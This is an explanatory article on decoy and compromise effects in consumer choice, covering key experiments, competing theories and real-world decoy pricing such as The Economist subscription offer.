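# Decoy Effects as Tools of Choice Manipulation by Optimizing Systems

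## What are decoys and compromise options?

The decoy effect is the tendency of people deciding between two options to shift toward one of them when a third option, which hardly anyone picks, is added. Marketing researchers at Duke University described it in the early 1980s, and psychologists and economists have studied it ever since, partly because it contradicts most standard models of choice. A related pattern, the compromise effect, draws people to whichever option lies in the middle of a range. Both effects depend on which options are shown together, so they matter to anyone who decides what to show and to the design of software that makes that decision, such as a recommender system that selects products to raise clicks or profit. They also matter for software that infers what people want from what they pick, since a choice may depend as much on the options shown as on the person's own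 wishes.

### A choice among beers

Suppose a buyer knows only the price of each six-pack of beer and its average quality rating, from 0 to 100, in a blind taste test. The options a person chooses among form a *choice set*, or menu. The buyer's choice set begins with Beer A, which is cheaper, and Beer B, which has a higher rating.

| Beer | Price | Quality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 | Cheaper of the two original beers |
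| B | $2.60 | 70 | Better of the two original beers |
| D | $1.80 | 40 | Same price as A, lower quality |
| E | $3.40 | 90 | Dearer and better than B |

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1981) used Beers A, B and D as an illustration. Beer E is invented, and continues the line from A through B, at 80 cents more for every 20 extra points of quality.

Beer D costs as much as A and rates ten points lower, so a buyer who considers only price and rating has no reason to choose it over A. Its only advantage over B is that it is cheaper. This relationship is called *asymmetric dominance*, meaning that D is no better than A on any attribute and worse on at least one, but better than B on at least one. A *decoy* is an option that is added to raise another option's share and that people rarely choose for itself. The option it helps is the *target* (here Beer A),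 and the option that loses choices to the target is the *competitor* (Beer B). The *attraction effect*, which many writers call the decoy effect, is the rise in the target's share when an asymmetrically dominated decoy is added to the choice set.

Which beer is the target depends on the decoy. Adding a beer at $3.00 rated 70 would make B the target, because the new beer is worse than B but not clearly worse than A. There are also several kinds of decoy for A. Beer D is a *range decoy*, because it stretches the range of quality, the attribute on which A is weak. A beer at $2.20 rated 50 would be a *frequency decoy*, which adds another level of price, the attribute on which A is strong. One at $2.20 rated 40 would do both.

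Dominance on paper may also differ from dominance as people perceive it. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, illustrate this with rectangles. A rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high has the same area as one 5 wide and 10 high. A third is 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares widths and heights separately will find the third inferior to the first but not to the second, while someone who judges only area will find it smaller than both, so it favors neither. Their working test is to offer the options in pairs. People should choose the target over the decoy nearly every time, but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy.

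Beer E, by contrast, has the highest rating, so no other beer dominates it, and some buyers will want it. Adding it moves B from the expensive end of the menu to the middle. The *compromise effect* is the rise in an option's share when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. Attraction and compromise are both *context effects*, a term for any influence that the other options in a choice set have on how people choose between two given options.

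A *phantom decoy* is an added option that people can see but cannot pick, such as a model marked out of stock. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) uses the term "phantom attraction effect" for cases where a phantom decoy is inferior to the target and still raises the target's share.

### Two rules of choice

Write P(x; S) for the probability that a person picks option x from the choice set S. *Regularity* is the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. For any x in S and any added option z:

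P(x; S ∪ {z}) ≤ P(x; S)

A new beer may take buyers from Beer A or leave A's buyers alone, but it cannot bring A new ones. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is a stricter rule. Under it, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else the choice set contains:

P(x; S ∪ {z}) / P(y; S ∪ {z}) = P(x; S) / P(y; S)

Independence implies that a new option draws buyers from the existing options in proportion to their shares. If 43 percent of buyers choose A and 57 percent choose B, and 2 percent then choose a new option instead, A would keep about 42 percent and B about 56 percent.

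Any violation of regularity also violates independence, as Rath and colleagues note, but independence can fail while regularity holds. Under independence, a new option reduces both original shares by the same factor, so independence has failed if either share grows. It also fails if the ratio between the shares changes, which can happen without either one growing. Amos Tversky's work on similarity in the 1970s showed that a new option tends to take the most share from the option it resembles, which was evidence against independence but not against regularity. As late as 1977, R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 model of choice assumes independence, described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had overturned.

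The attraction effect breaks both rules. It also reverses the similarity result, because the decoy usually lies closest to the option it helps.

Luce's model shares this failure with all *random utility models*, which economists and market researchers use to predict demand. In such a model, each option's value varies between people or occasions according to a fixed probability distribution, and each person takes the available option with the highest value. *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model* (Berbeglia, 2018) builds on an equivalent description, in which a population is made up of consumer types, each with its own ranking of all the options, and everyone picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. People who pick Beer A from a menu of A, B and D rank it above the other two, so they would also pick it from a menu of just A and B. Adding D therefore can't increase A's share,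 whatever the mix of types.

If D is a decoy dominated by A, so that everybody ranks A above D, only three rankings are possible: A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. Consumers with either of the first two rankings pick A whether or not D is on the menu, and those with the third pick B either way. The model therefore predicts that adding D changes nobody's choice. To produce an attraction effect, a model must drop the assumption that values stay fixed as the menu changes. It can let an option's value depend on the other options available (a *context-dependent choice model*) or, as Berbeglia does, include some consumer types that do not choose rationally.

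If nobody picks the decoy, A and B still divide all the buyers between them, so any change in the split raises one of their shares and violates regularity. Huber and colleagues conceded that such a violation would be trivial. They claimed that the share that rises should be the target's, whichever option is the target.

### The Duke experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto published their findings in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 1982, and a technical report from the previous year describes the design. They asked 153 graduate and undergraduate business students to choose in six product categories: beer, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets. Each choice set held a target, a competitor and a decoy. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups and rotated the roles, so that each of the two main options was the target for some groups and the competitor for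 others. Two weeks later, 102 of the students made the same choices without the decoys, so they saw the decoys removed rather than added.

Students picked the decoy 2 percent of the time. In 10 of the 12 comparisons (six categories, two possible targets in each), a larger share of students chose the target when the decoy was present, and the average gain was 7 percentage points. The effect varied widely, with television sets gaining an average of 13 points (one set rose from 25 to 46 percent) and lotteries losing half a point.

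The 7-point figure compares groups that only partly overlap, and Huber and colleagues did not treat it as a proper statistical test. For that, they followed 92 students through both sessions. Among these students, the target's share rose only 3 points, from 53 percent without the decoy to 56 percent with it. In 109 cases, a student switched between the target and the competitor, and 63 percent of those switches favored the target when the decoy was present, a statistically significant result (p < 0.05). A strict test of regularity counts people who chose the decoy as lost to the target, which lowers the figure to 59 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers suspected that students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. That is plausible, but this comparison is the cleanest test in the paper and its result is the weakest.

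The decoy's effect depended heavily on its position. Range decoys raised the target's share by 13 percentage points on average, decoys that combined range and frequency by 8, and pure frequency decoys by 4, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Moving a range decoy further out did not increase its effect. With no decoy, 43 percent chose Beer A, compared with 63 percent when the decoy was at $1.80 and 40 points, and 35 percent when it was at $2.20 and 40 points. Each of the last two figures comes from fewer than 40 students, so they are rough, but they suggest that an inferior option in the wrong place may not help its target.

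*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) repeated the test with 372 marketing students and found larger shifts. A $1.90 beer rated 65 took 31 percent of choices against a $2.80 beer rated 75. Its share rose to 43 percent with a decoy that favored it and fell to 19 percent with a decoy that favored the other beer. For one of the two cars, the share rose from 39 percent to 62 percent with a decoy in its favor and fell to 23 percent with a decoy against it. All of these were choices on paper, and later researchers have reported weaker, absent and even reversed effects with other materials.

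### Moving an option to the middle

Simonson's main new hypothesis was that someone unsure which attribute matters more might find the middle option easiest to defend, even if it dominates nothing. He tested this in five categories. In some, he added an extreme option to a pair. In others, he showed groups different but overlapping sets of three options from an ordered series, so that the same calculator, for example, was in the middle for one group and at the end for another.

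On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points larger when it was the middle option. Of eleven comparisons, eight were significant at the 5 percent level and one more at the 10 percent level. A $299 television took 48 percent of choices as the middle option and 23 percent otherwise. The share of a calculator with 16 functions rose from 26 to 48 percent when it was the middle option. One exception was a calculator with 24 functions, which took 45 percent in the middle, 36 percent at one end and 47 percent at the other.

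An extreme option helps its neighbor by making it a compromise, but also competes with it for the same buyers. Simonson therefore predicted only that the middle option would gain on the *other* original option, and left open whether its total share would rise or fall. For calculator batteries, he removed the competition by listing the extreme option as unavailable, so students could buy only the same two batteries in every case. When the list showed only those two, 57 percent chose the one with a 12-hour life and a 2 percent chance of corrosion over the one with 14 hours and 4 percent. That share rose to 66 percent when the list also showed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, and fell to 40 percent when it instead showed an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6 percent risk.

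Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, used more realistic materials, with pictures, descriptions and prices from a retail catalog. In their best-known experiment, 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras, the X-370 at $169.99 and the Maxxum 3000i at $239.99, and split evenly. Another 115 people saw the same two cameras plus the Maxxum 7000i at $469.99, and 22 percent took the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. Among people who took one of the original two, the middle camera's share rose from 50 to 72 percent. The result was the same when people first looked over five cameras, including these three, which suggests that the shift didn't come from learning about the range of cameras on the market by seeing the expensive model.

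Sometimes only one of the two extremes makes the middle option more attractive. In a test with cassette players at $39.99, $64.99 and $149.99, adding the most expensive player sharply improved the middle one's standing against the cheapest, but adding the cheapest did not reliably improve the middle one's standing against the most expensive. Simonson and Tversky called this pattern *polarization* and found it in several choices between quality and price, where people seemed to avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price.

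Decoys and extreme options differ by degree. Huber and colleagues imagined a shop that sells camel hair jackets at $100 and $150, then adds one at $250. The new jacket does not sell, but the $150 jacket starts to. No jacket strictly dominates another, since the $250 one may well be the finest. According to Simonson, the neighboring option benefits more from looking superior when the added option is close to it and plainly inferior, and more from being in the middle when the added option is further away.

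### Absolute share and relative share

Researchers measure these effects by the change in the target's *absolute share* or *relative share*. Absolute share is the target's share of all choices, while relative share excludes choices of the added option. *Attract the best*, a 2021 study of healthy and unhealthy food choices, uses relative share on the grounds that menus of two and three options are otherwise not comparable.

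Let t be the target's share when only the original pair is offered. After a third option is added, let t′ be the target's absolute share and d′ the added option's share. The target's relative share is then t′ / (1 − d′), which is never smaller than t′. The two measures are nearly equal for a true decoy, because d′ is close to zero, and exactly equal for a phantom. With an extreme option that sells, the target's absolute share can fall while its relative share rises. This happens whenever t′ is below t but above t × (1 − d′), which means the target loses a smaller fraction of its buyers than the competitor does. Four experiments by Simonson and Tversky cover this range of cases.

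| Target and competitor | Added option | Target's share before | Absolute share after | Share of added option | Relative share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross pen against $6 in cash | Unattractive pen | 36% | 46% | 2% | 47% |
| $239.99 camera against $169.99 camera | $469.99 camera | 50% | 57% | 21% | 72% |
| 90-octane gasoline against 93-octane | 87-octane gasoline | 68% | 64% | 27% | 88% |
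| $64.99 cassette player against $39.99 player | $149.99 player | 55% | 48% | 43% | 84% |

Stocking the $149.99 model would have hurt a shop that wanted to sell more of the $64.99 players, even though their relative share rose by 29 points. The camera's absolute share did rise, by 7 points, but that is well within sampling error for groups of this size, so the solid finding is the change in its relative share.

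The choice of measure also determines which rule is tested. A rise in absolute share violates regularity and so contradicts every random utility model. A rise in relative share violates independence, which is less serious because differences in taste can shift the ratio between two options even when every individual has a fixed ranking. Simonson and Tversky addressed this explanation for compromise options. Buyers of a new top-end camera should mostly be people who care about quality, and without it they would have bought the middle camera rather than the basic one. So if individuals maximize fixed values, then under fairly mild conditions the middle option should lose more than the basic one. In these experiments it lost less. This makes the compromise effect hard to reconcile with fixed preferences even where regularity holds, although the argument depends on those conditions, while the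 argument from the attraction effect does not.

Many later experiments drop the pair and compare two menus of three, one with an added option that favors A and one with an added option that favors B. This doubles the opportunity to see a shift, so the results look bigger. Simonson's $1.90 beer gained 12 points over its share in the pair, but the gap between its shares on the two three-beer menus was 24 points. The design also makes it easy to miscalculate the effect. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a person picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, and 10 and 15 times on the other. The target's relative shares are 60 and 40 percent, which average to 50, meaning no effect. Pooling the counts first gives 40 out of 75, or 53 percent,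 which falsely suggests a small effect. Several published studies had pooled their counts in this way. In simulations, Katsimpokis and colleagues found that pooling can also hide a real effect.

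## Why does an option that almost nobody picks change what people pick?

A seller who wants more people to buy Beer A ($1.80, 50 points) instead of Beer B ($2.60, 70 points) could add a range decoy, which matches A's price but rates lower, or a frequency decoy, which matches A's rating but costs more. Which decoy works better, and how far it should be from A, depends on why decoys work. Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations, which imply different choices for the seller.

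### Range and frequency

Huber and colleagues drew on the psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a value partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest values in view and partly by its rank among them. Widening the range makes the difference between two values seem smaller, and adding values between them makes it seem larger.

When the menu has only A and B, B's 20-point lead in quality covers the whole quality range. Adding beer D, which rates 40, widens that range to 30 points, so B's lead covers only two-thirds of it. We can score each beer from 0 to 1 on each attribute by its place in the range, then add the two scores. Without D, A gets 1 for price and 0 for quality, B gets the reverse, and they tie. With D, A's quality score rises to 0.33 and A wins by that amount. A frequency decoy at $2.20 and 50 points doesn't change either range,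 but it adds a price between $1.80 and $2.60, which should make A's saving seem larger.

If a decoy works by widening the range of ratings, the seller should pick the lowest-rated beer available at $1.80. A decoy rated 30 would give A a lead of 0.5, and one rated 10 a lead of 0.67. Yet Huber and colleagues saw no extra gain when they moved range decoys further out. The range rule also fails to produce a compromise effect, because adding Beer E, at $3.40 and 90 points, doubles both ranges and gives A, B and E the same score of 1. Choplin and Hummel (2005), in *Comparison-induced decoy effects*, studied a one-attribute version of the decoy effect that range-frequency theory could not account for.

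### Attribute weights

A decoy might instead change how much buyers care about price and quality. In one version, people give an attribute less weight when its range is wide, so a distant range decoy should again have a stronger effect. The economist Geoffrey Castillo tested this with decoys that doubled the usual attribute ranges, and rejected the explanation because they produced no more attraction than ordinary decoys. Douglas Wedell and Jonathan Pettibone had also found no support for it in the 1990s, although later researchers argued that the pair had misread the original weighting hypothesis.

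Attention could also shift the weights the other way. In *Attraction comes from many sources*, Marini, Ansani and Paglieri (2020) tracked the eyes of 50 people who chose between a smaller sum today and a larger sum in 2 to 18 weeks, and paid them according to one randomly drawn choice. Each decoy had the same date as its target and paid 10 percent less. With a decoy on the screen, people spent a larger share of their time looking at amounts. That should help the delayed option, which pays more, even when the immediate option is the target. Consistent with this, delayed choices rose from 42 to 48 percent when the decoy favored waiting, and fell only from 44 to 41 percent when it favored immediate payment.

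Marini and colleagues therefore suggest that a decoy may work best when it is inferior on the attribute where the target is already strong. This is a frequency decoy, the kind that had the weakest effect in the Duke experiment. They leave the question open because some people may take immediate money without comparing the options.

### An easy reason to choose

Simonson's idea that people pick whatever is easiest to defend applies to decoys as well as middle options. "A is better than D" is a reason to buy A that doesn't require weighing price against quality, and it may be enough for someone with weak preferences. In his experiments, the attraction effect tended to be stronger among students who expected to justify their choices to other people.

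If this account is right, the seller should pick a beer that is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. Once buyers notice the difference, making the decoy even worse should add nothing, which matches the Duke results. The account has more trouble explaining why the direction of the difference matters. It gives no reason why a range decoy should work better than a frequency decoy, and it implies that a beer both more expensive and worse than A should give buyers the best reason to choose A. At Duke, decoys of that kind worked less well than pure range decoys.

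### Loss aversion

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People choosing from a menu treat each option's disadvantages against the others as losses. Suppose that 80 cents and 20 quality points are each worth one unit, and that losses count double. Beer A gains one unit on price against B and loses one on quality, which counts as two, so its net score is −1. B scores −1 against A for the same reason. A scores −2 against E, and B scores −1. The totals are −3 for A, −2 for B and −3 for E, so B, the middle beer, wins because its disadvantages are all small.

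The same arithmetic produces an attraction effect. Beer A has no disadvantage against D and gains half a unit on quality, so its total rises to −0.5. Beer B gains 1.5 units on quality against D but loses one on price, which counts double, so its total is −1.5. Lowering D's quality further raises both totals equally and leaves A's lead unchanged. Raising D's price shrinks that lead, because B then looks less expensive beside D. On this account, the seller should match A's price exactly and go below its quality by any amount that buyers can see.

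Loss aversion is a less convincing explanation outside shopping. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) tested range, frequency and combined decoys in a perceptual task, and later researchers have used the same kind of task, in which people judge which rectangle has the largest area. It is hard to say what anyone loses by picking a taller, narrower rectangle. Rath and colleagues also cite reports of attraction effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime molds. These organisms don't need to justify their choices, so the reports also count against justification as a complete explanation.

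### Counting comparisons

Many recent models assume that people compare options two at a time and choose the one that wins most often. In the simplest version that Rath and colleagues describe, each pair of options produces one vote. The target beats the decoy and ties with the competitor. If the competitor ties with the decoy, the target wins 1–0. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the score is 1–1 and the decoy has no effect. Their test therefore requires a decoy that clearly loses to the target but not to the competitor.

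In other models, an option earns a point each time it beats another option on a single attribute. In an example from Stewart (2016), a strawberry cupcake earns a point for beating a blueberry muffin on icing, and a chocolate brownie earns one for beating the muffin on flavor. Among the beers, A beats B on price and D on quality, while B beats both A and D on quality. A and B earn two points each, so adding the decoy gives neither an advantage if buyers make every comparison equally often. These models produce an attraction effect only if buyers compare A with D more often than B with D.

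Eye-tracking evidence in *In the attraction, compromise, and similarity effects, alternatives are repeatedly compared* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2014) suggests that people repeatedly compare two options at a time on a single attribute. Participants looked more often at pairs of similar options. Marini and colleagues examined trials in which the decoy sat midway between the other two options. When the target was the immediate sum, people's eyes moved between target and decoy an average of 2.9 times, compared with 2.3 times between competitor and decoy. When the target was the delayed sum, the averages were 3.1 and 2.6. People who shifted their gaze between target and decoy more often were more likely to choose the target. This doesn't prove that looking causes choosing, because people also look longer at what they are about to pick. In this experiment, however, that tendency appeared only in the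 last 30 percent of the decision.

The size of each difference may matter as well as who wins. In the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator, a model of how evidence for each option builds up until one of them reaches a threshold, option *i* gains from a comparison with option *j* according to

V(i, j) = W_P × (P_i − P_j) + W_Q × (Q_i − Q_j)

where P and Q are the values of the two attributes and the weights W are larger when the values are similar. A decoy very close to the target gets a lot of weight but loses by very little, and a distant one loses by more but gets less weight, so the best position should be somewhere in between. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) instead borrows a formula from neuroscience, in which each comparison contributes the option's attribute value divided by the sum of both values:

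V(x; X) = Σₙ Σ_{y ≠ x} xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ)

A target scores 10 and 5 on two attributes where more is better, and a competitor scores 5 and 10. Without a decoy, they tie. A range decoy at 10 and 4 gives the target a lead of 0.008, about twice the 0.004 from a frequency decoy at 8 and 5. Moving the range decoy to 10 and 2 raises the lead to 0.048, so under this formula, range decoys help the target more when they are farther from it.

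The next table applies three of the simpler rules to decoys for Beer A. The columns use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. The last column shows the average gains across all product categories in the Duke experiment.

| Decoy | A's lead, range rule | A's lead, loss aversion | A's lead in votes, counting A–decoy comparisons twice | Target's gain at Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
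| $1.80, 40 points (range) | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1 | 13 points for range decoys overall |
| $1.80, 30 points (range, further out) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | No larger than for the nearer range decoy |
| $2.20, 50 points (frequency) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 points |
| $2.20, 40 points (both) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 points |

Loss aversion comes closest to the Duke results, but those come from small groups, and weighting the comparisons differently would change the vote column. In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) gave a large group of people real incentives to choose well among assets that varied in price and quality, and placed decoys all over the price–quality space instead of at a few standard positions. They explained the resulting map's regular structure with a single rule, that people judge each option's attribute values to be further from its rivals'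 values than they really are.

### What buyers can infer from a menu

Wernerfelt (1995) argued in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* that a fully rational buyer could show the same effect, which the explanations above treat as a quirk of judgment. A buyer may not know whether 20 more quality points are worth 80 cents to her, but know that she is about as fussy about beer as most people. She can then use the range on sale to work out what most people want, as *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains. With the same tastes, she reasonably picks B when shops stock A, B and E, and E when they stock B, E and an even better, more expensive beer.

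Buyers who reason this way don't necessarily raise the middle option's relative share. Suppose they range evenly from the least to the most fussy, and each chooses the beer at the matching place in the line. Half then choose each beer when there are two, and a third choose each when there are three, so B stays level with A. This reasoning can explain the 57 percent who took the middle Minolta camera in Simonson and Tversky's experiment only if more than half the buyers thought of themselves as near the middle, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

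*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) considers sellers as well as buyers. In a market equilibrium, a product line gives buyers useful information, so those who respond to it may be acting rationally even though they break the standard rules of choice. According to Kamenica, a firm may respond by introducing "premium loss leaders", expensive products of needlessly high quality. That the buyers' inference is sensible does not settle whether a seller who exploits it is manipulating them.

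On the informational account, a decoy's credibility matters as much as its position. An added beer has to look like something other people buy, because a buyer who knows the seller added it only to influence her learns nothing from it about other people's tastes. Beer D might help A by making A look like an ordinary beer rather than the worst on the market. A frequency decoy leaves A at the bottom of the quality range, so it should help less.

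Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of the effect comes from inference. They asked people to place the available products on a scale from low price and quality to high, then used the answers to predict the context effect that inference alone would produce. For the products they tested, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories. This is the most direct evidence for the inference account, but it leaves a third of the average effect unexplained.

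Bertini and Wathieu offer less decisive support. In three controlled experiments and a natural one, people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. In their explanation, buyers infer from a crowded range that other people care about small differences in quality. But range-frequency theory makes the same prediction, because extra quality levels make the difference between good and bad seem larger.

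### Evidence that separates the explanations

Inference about a market can't explain every case. Simonson and Tversky's camera buyers, for example, had already looked over a wider selection. The people in the experiment by Marini and colleagues didn't need a market to know what 93 euros is worth, and people don't rely on other shoppers to judge the area of a rectangle. The effects for money and rectangles are small, at 3 to 6 percentage points for money. Perhaps inference adds to a modest effect of comparison when people shop for unfamiliar goods, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

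The accounts also differ on who should be most susceptible. If buyers learn from the menu, novices should respond more than experts. If the attraction effect is a flaw in decision-making, it should be smallest where people decide consistently and well, as Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) pointed out. But carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Simonson's students were more susceptible when they expected to defend their choices, and Marini and colleagues found that people took an average of 9.8 seconds when a decoy moved them to the target, against 8.2 seconds when they stayed with the competitor despite the decoy. Time may still help, since the effect can decline when people can revise a first choice.

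Presentation order is a harder test for most of these theories. Explanations based on range, loss aversion and inference all depend on which options are available, so rearranging the same three should make no difference. Evans, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students saw three rectangles in a row and picked the largest. The target and competitor had equal areas. Across all arrangements, the target's relative share was 53 percent (50 would mean no effect). It was 59 or 66 percent when the target was in the middle, depending on which side the decoy was on. It fell to 37 or 43 percent when the competitor separated the target from the decoy, a reversal known as a *repulsion effect*.

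Evans and colleagues conclude that people more easily compare options that are next to each other. If so, a seller should put the decoy right beside the target. But a general preference for the middle position would produce much of the same pattern. When the decoy was in the middle, next to both other options, the target's share was 52 percent in one arrangement and 62 percent in the other.

Evans and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 50 students, showing the rectangles one at a time for a second each. The target took about 60 percent of choices when the competitor came first, and about 40 percent when the target came first. The order effect was almost the same in a second experiment, where the decoy was equally inferior to both rectangles and so favored neither. Most of the effect therefore can't come from dominance. They attribute it to forgetting, because whatever favored the first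 rectangle fades by the time people decide. Their model predicted choices better than simpler rules for about half the students, and the simpler rules did better for the rest, so a single explanation may not fit everyone.

*Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (2023) attributes missing and reversed effects to the way people divide their attention among options. Rath and colleagues put more emphasis on whether the decoy is truly inferior to only one option. They arranged shapes in a triangle so that no option was in the middle. With stars, people saw that the decoy was inferior to the target much more reliably than they saw that it was inferior to the competitor. The target's relative share was 53.6 percent. With rectangles, that gap was about half as large, and the target's share was 50.1 percent. This supports the vote-counting account, although the tasks also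 differed between the two kinds of shape.

We don't yet know where a decoy works best. Range decoys did best in the Duke experiment with products, while the results of the experiment with sums of money lean toward frequency decoys, and the two experiments differ in almost everything else. We also don't know how much of the effect on real shoppers comes from inference rather than comparison. One way to find out would be to tell buyers that a seller had added an option at random. They would then have no reason to infer anything from its presence, but they could still compare it with the other options.

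## How do sellers use decoys, and do they work on real buyers?

*Decoy pricing* means setting the price of one product mainly to change how buyers see another, usually one that earns the seller more. Sellers can do this without knowing why it works. *Adding a 'decoy option' may give extra boost to crowdfunding* (2022), a news release from Iowa State University, gives the example of an ice cream shop that charges $3 for one scoop, $4 for two and $4.50 for three. Few people will want two scoops at that price, but the two-scoop cone makes the three-scoop cone look like a bargain.

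The second scoop costs $1 and the third costs 50 cents, which favors the largest cone even though it doesn't strictly dominate the cheaper two-scoop cone. Simonson and Tversky called this kind of comparison *trade-off contrast*. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, illustrate it with three cars. One gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, another gets 35 for $35,000, and the last gets 36 for $42,000. An extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first two cars and $7,000 between the last two, which may make the middle car look like good value.

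Many sellers offer *good-better-best* tiers, which are three versions of a product at rising prices. The top tier may help the middle one by making it the compromise, but the seller expects to sell all three. Tiers also serve buyers who want more than others and will pay for it, so a three-tier price list is weak evidence that anyone is steering buyers. A tier that costs almost as much as the next one up but offers much less is more suspicious. In UBC Sauder's *Retailers use 'decoy effect' to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021), the marketing researcher Chunhua Wu points to Apple's top iPhones, which he says can differ little in price but a lot in features. That is his interpretation, and Apple may have set those prices for other reasons.

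A seller may be able to use an existing product as a decoy instead of creating one. John Doyle, who ran an early decoy experiment in a grocery store, suggested leaving an older model on the shelf next to its improved replacement, according to Business Psychology. A rival's inferior product could also work as a decoy, but the seller doesn't control it and it may soon disappear.

Whether a decoy pays depends on profit margins as well as shares. Let t and c be the shares of shoppers who pick the target and the competitor, and let t′, c′ and d′ be the shares of the target, the competitor and the added option once all three are on sale. If the seller earns m_T, m_C and m_D on each sale, profit per shopper changes by

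(t′ − t) × m_T + (c′ − c) × m_C + d′ × m_D

For a true decoy, d′ is close to zero, so if everyone buys something, the gain is the share of shoppers who switch to the target multiplied by the difference between the two margins. For a tier that sells, the last term may matter more than the others.

### The Economist's subscription offer

The best-known example of decoy pricing, included in Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, is a subscription offer from *The Economist*. The magazine charged $59 a year for online access, $125 for the print edition and $125 for both. Print buyers could get online access at no extra charge, so the print-only subscription looks like a decoy for the combined one.

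The behavioral economist Dan Ariely put the offer to business students and described their answers in his bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008). With all three options, 16 percent chose online access, nobody chose print alone and 84 percent chose both. When Ariely removed the print-only option, 68 percent chose online access and 32 percent chose both. At the listed prices, the decoy would have raised revenue from about $80 to $114 per student. But the students answered in class without paying anything, and we can't tell from their answers how many people subscribed to the magazine.

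Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had already tried the same offer on 59 business students for *Extending Compromise Effect Models*. The combined subscription's share was 43 percent without the decoy and 72 percent with it. Frederick and colleagues tried twice to repeat this result with many more people and failed both times. Among 256 picnickers in Boston, the combined subscription's share was 26 percent without the decoy and 23 percent with it. Among 2,003 Google Surveys respondents, it was 25 percent without the decoy and 21 percent with it.

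In the Google survey, 18 percent of people picked the print-only decoy when it was offered, probably because many were answering carelessly to get back to the web page they wanted. Among the rest, 26 percent chose the combined subscription, compared with 25 percent when there was no decoy. Yet at the listed prices, revenue would have risen from about $75 to $85 per respondent, because some people said they would pay $125 for the worse deal. A seller who looked only at revenue could mistake this increase for an attraction effect.

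### Numbers and pictures

The subscription tests were part of a broader challenge to the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies and concluded that it rarely occurs unless buyers see every attribute as a number. Most earlier experiments described each option with a pair of figures, such as a price and a quality rating, whereas someone shopping for a television usually judges quality by looking at the picture on the screen.

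In 19 of the studies, people chose among things they could see, taste or recognize. For example, they chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a moldy orange, or between two flavors of Kool-Aid, with or without a diluted version of one. None of these studies found a significant attraction effect. The target's share fell in 14 of them, but only one decline was statistically significant. In that study, a bottled spring water's share fell from 70 to 52 percent when the researchers added another spring water called Duck Fart. The researchers suggest that a bad product can taint a similar good one.

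Some of these declines can be explained more simply by people choosing the supposed decoy, which up to 13 percent did. For hotel rooms, the target's share of all choices fell from 70 to 67 percent, but its share among people who did not choose the decoy rose to 77 percent. By the second measure, the target gained in about a third of the 19 studies. This is still not evidence for an attraction effect, but it weakens the suggestion that repulsion is the normal result.

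Other studies offered similar choices in two formats. One group saw the chance of winning a gamble, or the picture quality of a television, as a number, while another saw the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, or the picture quality as a photograph. The table gives the target's absolute share without and with a decoy.

| Target and competitor | Shown as a number | Shown as a picture |
|---|---|---|
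| 28% chance of $516 against 73% chance of $197 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 against 73% chance of $12 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| $350 television against $503 television | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

All three increases in the number column are significant, and none of the changes in the picture column is significant at the 5 percent level. Frederick and colleagues take this as evidence that pictures don't support the kind of comparison that makes a decoy work.

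In the gambles, the target's share with the decoy present was almost the same in both formats (28 and 26 percent for one gamble, 37 and 35 percent for the other). The shares differed much more without a decoy, where drawing the chance as a wheel made the risky gamble more popular by about as much as the decoy did. Another possible explanation, then, is that the wheel already made a 28 percent chance look less bad beside a 73 percent chance, which left the decoy little to add.

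Two follow-up studies asked people to turn the pictures into numbers themselves before choosing. Estimating the chance of winning a gamble did not produce an attraction effect, but rating photographs of televisions did, and the target's share rose from 34 to 41 percent. Having numbers in mind therefore seems to help decoys work a little at best.

Changing the format can also change what people think they are choosing. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their television studies, where the numbers were average ratings from a separate group. They found it could be serious with verbal descriptions of orange juice that stood for scores of 70, 50 and 30, as only 10 percent of people rated all three within 10 points of those scores. The gambles are better evidence because people accurately judged the chances shown on the wheels, with average estimates of 71 and 28 percent for true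 chances of 73 and 28 percent.

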